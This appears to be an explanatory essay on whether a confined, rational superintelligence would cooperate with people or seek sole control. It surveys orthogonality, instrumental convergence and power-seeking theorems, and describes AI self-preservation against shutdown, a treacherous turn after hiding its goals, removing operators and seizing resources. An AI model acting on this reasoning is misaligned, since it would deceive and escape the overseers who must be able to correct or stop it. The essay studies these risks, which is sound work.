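# Would a Confined, Perfectly Rational AI Stay Friendly or Try to Eliminate Its Rivals?

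## The two arguments and the terms they use

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how a machine far more capable than any human would treat people. In a simplified case, engineers build an AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task and makes no errors in reasoning. They run it on a computer with no network connection, exchange text with it through a terminal, and control the power switch. Some writers argue that the AI would cooperate with people because cooperating is rational. Others argue that the same reasoning would lead it to remove everyone who threatens it now or could threaten it later, until it held sole control.

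The case is idealised, because real systems make mistakes and real isolation can be breached. Without these flaws, whatever the AI does follows from its goals, situation and reasoning, which are what the two sides argue about.

### The AI and its box

A boxed AI, or confined AI, is one whose operators deliberately restrict its channels to the outside world. The philosopher David Chalmers treats confinement as an external way to constrain an AI and giving it good values as the internal way, according to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*.

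Confining an AI to a box limits what it can do but leaves it some influence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues use the word "affordances" for the range of actions open to an agent, and so for its ability to bring about the outcomes it aims at. A person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but paralysed, has no affordances in this sense, however intelligent. A boxed AI has some, because its operators read what it writes and may act on it. Internet access would give it many more. Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely, and that human hackers have achieved a lot from a keyboard.

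### What "perfectly rational" means

In most of this literature, rationality means instrumental rationality: choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Decision theorists make the idea exact with the rule of expected-utility maximisation. The agent picks the action

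$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action the agent can take and *o* is an outcome that might follow from it. *P(o | a)* is the probability the agent assigns to that outcome if it takes the action, and *U(o)*, the utility, measures how well the outcome serves the agent's goal. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability of every possible outcome by its utility and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest sum.

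One of Bostrom's examples of an alien goal is calculating the decimal places of pi. Suppose an AI with only this goal can choose between two programs. The first is certain to produce one million digits. The second has a 60 per cent chance of producing two million and a 40 per cent chance of crashing and producing none. If every digit counts equally, the first program has an expected utility of 1,000,000 and the second 0.6 × 2,000,000 = 1,200,000, so the AI runs the second. If instead reaching one million digits is worth 1 and anything short of that is worth 0, the first program has an expected utility of 1 and the second 0.6, so the AI runs the first. The AI uses the same probabilities and reasoning in both cases. Its choice changes only because *U* has changed, and the rule puts no condition on what *U* may contain.

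An AI can be perfectly rational in this sense and still be ignorant. If a boxed AI has poor information about its surroundings, its probabilities are only the best estimates available to it, and a faultless choice can turn out badly. The formula does not involve consciousness either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could be dangerous if misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers intended or from human interests. Developers train AI systems towards increasingly complex strategic behaviour, which can have its effects whether or not the systems experience anything.

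### Friendly goals and friendly behaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the word "friendly" its technical use and set out a design for benevolent machines in *Creating Friendly AI*. The word can describe an AI's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, or its behaviour. Friendly goals include human welfare or deference to human control. Friendly behaviour is cooperation, whether the AI cooperates because it has friendly goals or because it calculates that cooperating serves other goals.

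An example from economics shows how much the two can differ. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare zero weight and whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. The machine does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished (by a fine, a cap on its electricity, or the loss of its internet connection). Thompson solves the game by working backwards from the last move. If people are better off punishing the theft than tolerating it, they will punish it. The machine foresees this and buys the zinc. Everyone who deals with it sees a well-behaved customer, even though its only goal is still to make paperclips.

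Friendly behaviour can also be deliberate deception. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI weaker than humans would have good reason to hide any goals humans would oppose, and to act as though it shared human goals until it was strong enough to pursue its own. Writers on AI safety call the moment it stops pretending a treacherous turn.

"Moral" is a different word again. An AI could act on sincere moral convictions and still be a disaster for people. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, grants that one can well imagine machines concluding, on moral grounds, that it would be best to do away with all of humanity except one "Noah" family and start afresh. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full breadth of human abilities.)

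### What a singleton is

The hostile argument ends in a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to challenge it. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

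Bostrom leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten or thwart. He also counts arrangements that have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense. A shared moral code might also qualify. If the code requires followers to favour one another, then once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another well enough, it is in everyone else's interest to join, and the code spreads to everyone. It would amount to a singleton if it were also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

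A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform or oppressive. It could contain a wide variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine in that position might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and the inhabitants might hardly notice it in daily life.

Singletons can therefore be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom argues that any singleton can solve global coordination problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. His examples include arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone was competing for. But a singleton also concentrates risk. A state that ruins its economy today may lose emigrants to better-run neighbours, fall behind them, or learn from their example, whereas a singleton that goes bad has no neighbours to overtake it or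 set an example. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but that forecast, the singleton hypothesis, is separate from the definition.

An AI that seeks to become a singleton is trying to reach a position from which nobody can displace it. It is not necessarily trying to kill everyone, and what happens to others depends on its goals and on how it reaches that position.

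### The argument for cooperation

The friendly argument is short:

1. The AI is rational.
2. Reason, or at least prudence, recommends cooperating with others.
3. So the AI cooperates.

Nearly everything rests on the second premise, and its defenders support it in two quite different ways.

In the moral version, being rational requires behaving decently. Kornai defends this version, building on the work of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. In Gewirth's view, anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to act at all, and so must claim a right to them. To be consistent, they must grant the same right to every other agent that acts for a purpose. Gewirth calls this rule the principle of generic consistency, and it is related to the Golden Rule. An AI able to follow the reasoning would have to accept the rule or contradict itself, whatever its utility function. Kornai adds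 the condition that someone must first turn Gewirth's argument into a formally verified proof.

The prudential version requires much less of the AI, which cooperates because it benefits from doing so. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, an agent resolves to be ethical and to improve its community in order to get help, prevent interference and reach its own goals. The community's role is to punish those who behave badly, if only by refusing to work with them. Thompson's zinc buyer reasons in much the same way, without using ethical terms. Turchin extends the prudential advice to relations among machines in *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay addressed to an AI that does not yet exist. He recommends that it cooperate with other AIs rather than try to destroy them and be the only one. He also warns it against irreversible changes, since it may come to regret them.

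In the moral version, the AI owes cooperation even to people who can neither help nor harm it, whereas in the prudential version, its cooperation depends on what others can offer or withhold.

### The argument for sole control

The hostile argument has more steps:

1. The AI has some final goal.
2. Its own survival serves that goal.
3. Others are able to threaten its survival.
4. Removing those others is feasible and worth the cost.
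5. Rivals that may arise in the future are threats too.
6. So the AI seeks sole control.

The list does not include malice. Bengio and colleagues stress that, unlike fictional villains, the AIs in their scenarios do harm in pursuing their goals, not out of hatred for humans. Almost any goal satisfies the first premise. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) uses the example of a chess computer whose only purpose is to win. Even that machine has a reason to avoid being switched off mid-game, because it cannot win while it is off. The second premise generalises the example and is one case of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same means. The paper adds that this does not show that every AI is self-protective, only that an AI with a particular goal may have a reason to stay active if doing so helps with the goal.

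For a boxed AI the third premise hardly needs defending, because the people outside hold the switch.

The fourth premise is that, of all the actions open to the AI, one that removes the threat has the highest expected utility under the formula. The AI could do this in several ways. In the sequence that Bengio and colleagues describe, it first ends its dependence on humans and then makes sure that they cannot disable it. Killing them is the extreme case, which would guarantee that they never pose a threat again. But an AI could also remove the threat without harming its operators, by making itself impossible to switch off.

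The fifth premise extends the argument to rivals that don't yet exist. People who have built one powerful AI can build another, whose goals may conflict with those of the first. The rival may even be the AI's own successor. Bengio and colleagues note that a self-preserving system that knew a newer version would replace it might have to act quickly, without being certain that its plan would work. An AI that tried to permanently prevent all such challenges would be seeking the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition.

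Public versions of this argument tend to be simpler. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' claims about AI risk into chains of premises. On the pessimistic side, it counts 14 chains, from 12 speakers, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. These chains also include self-preservation and resource acquisition, but they add a premise missing from the list above, that most possible goals have no place for humans. They end in human extinction or a comparable catastrophe and do not mention rival AIs. Going from "humans are in the way" to "nobody else may ever hold power" therefore requires a separate argument.

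### "Rational" and "stay friendly"

Both arguments begin with a rational AI, but "rational" may not mean the same thing in each. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest discomfort on any other day. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning, predicting and matching means to ends, and so be fully rational in the instrumental sense.

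The hostile argument and the prudential case for cooperation both require only that thin standard, so they contradict each other directly. Cooperating and attacking cannot both be the single best action for a given AI in a given situation. The moral case for cooperation requires a thicker standard, under which a rational agent must also recognise the claims of others. Someone who accepts Kornai's conclusion and someone who accepts the hostile argument might therefore not disagree about any particular machine, because an AI could be fully rational by the thin standard but not by the thicker one.

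The phrase "stay friendly" also assumes that the AI was friendly at the start. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore examines scenarios in which an AI turns on people even though its makers programmed it to be friendly, and he dismisses these scenarios as logically incoherent. Thompson starts with a machine that never had any regard for people. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how to produce benevolence with current training methods, so they do not assume it. Loosemore's case raises the question of whether friendly goals would last and keep guiding what the machine does. Thompson's machine has no such goals, so the question is how long it would benefit from behaving well.

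The hostile argument also applies to an AI that starts out friendly. Its first premise requires only that the AI have some final goal, and protecting people is one. An AI devoted to human welfare can do more for people if it survives, and it might regard a careless rival as a danger to them. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a friendly superintelligent machine. An AI could therefore, in principle, remain friendly and still remove its rivals.

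## Whether reason alone would give an AI good goals

The moral version of the friendly argument, which Kornai defends, depends on a strong assumption that a perfectly rational AI would work out what is morally right and, because it is rational, do it. This assumption has some intuitive support. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) repeats computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, although large parts of the German population did. Their intellect seems to have helped them see what was wrong. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes a similar unspoken assumption that AI becomes more moral as its performance improves.

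The example is weak evidence about machines, because the scientists had human sympathies long before they reasoned about politics. Many of them, including Einstein, were also Jews whom the regime was persecuting.

### Kant and Hume on reason and motive

David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. For example, someone who believes a cup contains poison will refuse to drink from it only if they want to live. Immanuel Kant held that reason itself sets requirements for what we choose, so some aims are irrational and a fully rational agent would also be fully moral.

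Chalmers applied this disagreement to AI. If Kant is right, and greater intelligence brings greater rationality of Kant's kind, then as machines design ever more intelligent machines, their morals should improve along with their intelligence, and the last in the series should be benign. But these machines might also be hard to control, since a machine that can recognise irrational values might discard the ones its makers installed. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain. He adds that even if Kant was right about reason, more intelligent machines might not be more moral. Kant's "rationality" may already include morality, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense. Or intelligence might influence values without making them more moral.

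In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) considers the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's defence of Kant's idea perhaps the best modern one. In this tradition, an agent becomes ethical by seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world. Allan Gibbard replied by imagining a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering. If such a man is possible, an agent can be consistent without being ethical. He is also a problem for the argument Kornai takes from Gewirth, in which agents must grant others the rights they claim for themselves, because he need not claim any rights. He can want freedom, and take it, without believing that anyone owes it to him.

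### From moral truth to moral action

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates three claims that the moral version needs:

1. Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are (he calls this moral cognitivism).
3. Knowing them compels such an agent to act on them (moral internalism).

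He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

An agent could accept the first two claims and still not act on them. Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, in a world where the Ten Commandments are the true morality. The machine works out that killing all humans would violate the commandments but improve its chances of winning. It is right about morality, but the commandments have no bearing on its goal, so it kills them.

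An AI deciding whether to adopt a better goal could only judge the options by the goal it already has. Häggström imagines an AI that maximises paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which is nearly always its current one. Dung makes the same point with football. Someone who wants their team to win has a reason to keep that goal, because if they changed it they might end up playing for the other side. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and allows some exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it.

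The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips could not come to value something else. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would show that its goal had never been paperclips, but something like "paperclips until I find a worthier goal". He concedes that this is a little circular. His answer assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which would be impossible if all three claims were true.

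The third claim is the most disputed. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45 per cent favoured its rival, externalism. If views on the two questions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to be externalists.

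Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI need not be psychologically normal. The AI in this debate is practically rational at least in the sense that it chooses good means to its ends, but it may not meet the condition if practical rationality involves more than that.

Dung then grants the strong version, in which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. He argues that even this would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound advice, yet be unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person can exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, if a superintelligence announced that killing is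 wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. A defender of Kant might answer that this machine lacks some moral knowledge and so is not perfectly rational. But the machine could plan just as well without that knowledge, and its ability to plan is what makes it dangerous.

Even an AI that satisfied all three claims might not be good *for humans*. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example that if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to maximise pleasure, a moral superintelligence would rearrange matter into whatever form yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that form, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested that if people could still choose the machine's values, they could compromise by letting it convert almost the whole accessible universe while keeping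 the Milky Way for humans and their descendants.

### The orthogonality thesis

The main alternative to the moral version is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom writes that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality. Under this thesis, nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible, with a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to become stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

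Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some moral beliefs might motivate an agent by themselves, but a strong enough desire could override them. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still make it pursue any goal they chose.

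All of this concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that successfully training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. That is enough to defeat the claim that a rational AI *must* be good, but a defender of the friendly argument can still say that it probably would be.

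The philosopher Peter Railton offers some support for this weaker claim. According to Dung, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common basis, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI that developed one ability would tend to develop the other, and engineers could not easily remove its moral sense without damaging its other abilities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that language models, the systems behind chatbots, consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. The paper objects to assuming without argument that a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions worse than language models do.

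Understanding an instruction is still different from wanting to follow it, and Dung thinks current methods of building AI keep the two separate. In reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward, engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing systems, for example, have become highly skilled at a pointless goal, collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung does not claim that this settles the matter, since the broad abilities of a superintelligence might not be able to grow out of just any reward, and the argument may not extend to systems trained in other ways.

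Other positions lie between "almost any goal" and "only the right one". Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing an AI that revises its goals as moving through a space of possible goals until it stops. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and would always stop at the same point if the three claims behind the moral version are true. But there might be a moderate number of stopping points, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to work out which ones were good and start the AI somewhere that would lead it to one of them.

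### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but deny that this makes superintelligence a threat to humanity's existence. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument for that threat has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that "intelligence" means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, in the first premise, and skill at reaching a given goal in the second. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

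Müller and Cannon do not think that using "intelligence" in a single sense would repair the argument. They argue that people with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, so a machine with far more of it should be able to do so too. A chess program has only instrumental intelligence. It is harmless because it deals only with the board, and to become dangerous it would have to take account of things outside the game, including its power supply and its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program, and find it arbitrary that on the usual account it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning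 at Go".

Häggström replies that the program can consider both thoughts. But intelligence also involves rejecting what is false, and a cleverer agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means important for the program's goal, then nothing is more important than winning at Go, and a clever program will conclude this. There is also a reason for the line, because the off switch matters to the program's goal, as it does for a chess computer, whereas doubts about the value of Go would not help it win. If "important" has some objective meaning, the program may well agree that other things matter more, but it would then need a reason to care about them, which is the third claim again.

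Müller and Cannon recognise that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, though they regard this as an additional assumption that needs defending. That is fair, but the view that insight brings motivation is also an assumption.

Their stronger point is that humans do change their goals. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as wanting to breathe or eat, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Häggström argues that people try out one life goal after another because they are confused about what they want. Dung and Häggström both assume that an AI would have a fixed final goal and would know what it was.

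### Goals that an AI has to work out for itself

Petersen doubts this assumption. Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that snap at first use, or clips in a computer simulation. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

Petersen admits that learning a final goal sounds impossible, a difficulty he calls "Hume's dilemma". If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was already its real goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. He proposes that the AI use overall coherence as its standard, which he argues is too formal to count as a goal. The AI adjusts its beliefs, its plans and its reading of the goal until they fit together, and any of them can be revised. People do much the same when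 they start from a vague wish to be happy and work out what they really want.

Even the thin standard of rationality puts some limits on final goals, because it requires them to be coherent. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman named Hortense. Like Parfit's man, Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen argues that she is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own principle of goal-content integrity. This argument does not rule out a goal like making paperclips, though, because a machine could want paperclips every day without any such conflict.

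Petersen's argument from coherence to ethics starts with how a coherent agent cooperates with its future self. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so an AI would find no sharp difference between a future self and a descendant that carries on its project. The project also includes the AI's designers, who wanted paperclips for a reason. Even a mad scientist seeking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store would have got her purposes from somewhere. Since no sharp lines separate one agent's goals from another's, the AI ends up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

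The doubtful step is the one back to the designers. An AI could learn exactly what its designers wanted and treat that as just a fact about its own history. People know that they have sexual desires because natural selection favoured those who left offspring, yet they use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen himself gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical", because several plausible claims would all have to be true. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described clip. If a goal like that could drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

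### Whether intelligent agents pursue a single goal

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and denies that a truly intelligent agent could be devoted to one goal. An agent that judged every option by its effect on a single goal would have far too much to calculate. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. He calls this explosion of options the frame problem.

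In his view, intelligence copes only because values direct attention to the few options that matter. Evolution has given animals many such values, from the taste that makes them spit out a bitter berry to human social norms. These values often conflict, and no single utility function combines them. He thinks this conflict is useful because competing concerns restrain extreme solutions.

Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn values along with facts from human writing. A model asked to design a system for maximum paperclip production will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He also argues that no machine could carry out a plan to eliminate every possible obstacle to its goal. These obstacles would include rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and the remedies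 interfere with one another, as when replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but makes rust possible.

There are too many options to check them all, but a single-minded agent doesn't need to. The program AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, and its only goal is to win. It narrows its search with learned estimates of which moves and positions lead to victory. So an intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, but that sense need not be ethical. An AI also can remove the obstacles that matter most to it, such as the people who control its power switch, without removing every obstacle.

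Having many values does not by itself conflict with maximising expected utility either, because *U* can contain any number of terms. Heylighen claims that real agents have no fixed way of weighing their values. If he is right, the perfectly rational AI of this debate is a poor model of the systems people are likely to build, and the single-minded paperclip maximiser is a worse one. That would be good news about what is likely, but reason would have little to do with it, because in his account language models get their values from human texts and from training on human feedback, and their goals from their users. He also warns against letting AI agents replicate. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread best, and they might begin to compete with people for electricity.

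### Waser's argument from community

Waser argues on prudential grounds that ethics is the most rational policy for an agent living among others, and his argument does not depend on moral truths. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) restates this argument, which he first made in 2008 against the prediction that AIs would pursue resources as human sociopaths do. He offered humans as the counterexample. He argued that any agent with enough foresight will realise that it can ignore other people's interests only for a short time before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

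Fox and Shulman (2010) replied in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* that an AI might be too powerful for the villagers to threaten. Responding to a talk by Fox, Lincoln Cannon (2010) summarises the underlying point in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* He writes that this instrumental benevolence results from other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, which they may lack over a superintelligence. Waser's argument therefore applies to a boxed AI only while the AI depends on its operators.

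Waser answers that a group of diverse agents does better than one immense agent, so sociability will always prove the stronger drive eventually, even if no one can threaten the AI. But if an AI no longer needed protection or supplies, this would be a reason to keep others around only if they contributed something to its goal that it could not produce itself. It might get the same variety from modified copies of itself, which it could control more easily than people. And if its goal were to calculate the digits of pi, people would add very little.

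Waser admits that a poorly designed AI could stay sociopathic long enough to be a problem. Fox and Shulman also consider whether intelligence might lead an AI to develop a lasting benevolent disposition or to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge every route to benevolence they consider, including these two, insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately provide for it.

Waser proposes a design of that kind. He writes that the "moral sense", not rationality, holds humans in check. People often behave well because of emotions such as guilt and shame, which they cannot simply remove. He would therefore give an AI moral emotions that it could not modify and that could overrule its calculations. He wants those emotions to enforce unbreakable rules, including one that no AI should want to be without a peer.

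## Whether most goals lead to self-protection

If reason does not supply an AI with good goals, the AI could have almost any goal. The hostile argument doesn't depend on which one, because its second premise is that nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself. This is the best-known case of instrumental convergence. Supporters first defended it with informal arguments and later with theorems, and critics have questioned both.

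### Why survival and resources are useful

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

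Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, uses a chess robot to argue that an AI would try to survive. The robot has the same reason to stay switched on as the chess computer in the argument for hostility. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained the logic to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

In 2012, Bostrom listed five convergent means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. His argument for survival applies to any agent whose goal extends into the future, because an agent that still exists later can usually do something to make success more likely. The agent doesn't need to fear death. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without feeling an urge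 to do it.

Software can copy itself, so Bostrom thinks an AI might care more about preserving its goals than about preserving any one machine it runs on. Omohundro's later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that a system with copies in many places loses less when one is destroyed. Each copy would still want to survive, since it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. A boxed AI normally has no copies outside the box, so it has more reason to care about being switched off.

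Resources help for similar reasons. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom argues that even a very modest goal can lead an AI to seek more resources. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count, because every check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if the resources had a better use or if using them meant losing something it valued. He adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or that faces competitors of similar power. Rivals complicate the reasoning, he writes, "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

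Some goals do not fit the pattern. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If Sia stopped to gather resources or improve her mind, the milk would be late. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails.

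One answer is that getting such things would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about Sia's desires. That is true of some drawbacks, but a more capable agent can also do the same job with less time and energy, and it could use what it saves to pursue almost any goal.

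### When an agent takes resources instead of leaving them

An AI that cared nothing about people might be expected to ignore them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test this idea. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent acts in every region. Some actions use up resources such as energy, and some produce them. The agent's utility is

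$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the final state of region *i* and *U<sub>i</sub>* measures how much the agent values that state. The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the largest total. Suppose that people live in one region and that the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that *U<sub>i</sub>* is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and has no permanent cost, as when solar panels pay back the energy spent on making them. They prove three theorems:

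1. If a cheap lunch in the people's region is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region.
2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes them.
3. The same is true of an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the region could ever matter to it.

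Suppose events in the people's region can change the agent's utility by at most 5 units, while using the region's resources elsewhere would add 8 units. By the third theorem, every best plan takes the resources.

The "Bit Universe" example shows what can happen to the people's region. Each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it does not care about the people's region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit there except perhaps one. If it does care, it burns bits or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 is left. In both cases, people who liked a particular mixture of 0s and 1s lose it.

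The agent will also trade with people, but only while it gains more from trading than from taking their resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore accept Waser's case for cooperation only when the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They doubt that a far stronger machine would leave Earth alone, because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and the living matter on it holds about a hundred million more.

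The theorems concern resources much more than survival. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so it can "die" only if the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all its useful actions once a region enters a certain state. It also knows the result of everything it does, which a boxed AI would not. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that results like these depend mainly on how an agent trades one value against another, and little on instrumental convergence. An agent that valued the people's region highly enough would not meet the condition of the third theorem. The model takes the agent's goals as given, so it cannot show whether a real AI would value the region that much.

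### Counting the goals that favour survival

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), presented at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Turner, Smith and colleagues asked how many goals make avoiding shutdown the best choice.

A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent stands at a fork. One path leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. Shutdown and each room carry a reward. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so its brief time in the corridor makes no difference, and it heads for the outcome with the largest reward.

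Suppose someone draws the rewards for shutdown and the three rooms independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown 75 per cent of the time, although nobody gave it a goal of surviving. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown 99 per cent of the time.

Shutdown and each of the three rooms are equally likely to be the best option, at one time in four. The agent usually avoids shutdown because choosing it means giving up all three rooms.

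The theorem itself does not require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest reward to shutdown, and 18 give it to a room. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements like these.

They also give an exact definition of power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

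$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\right]$$

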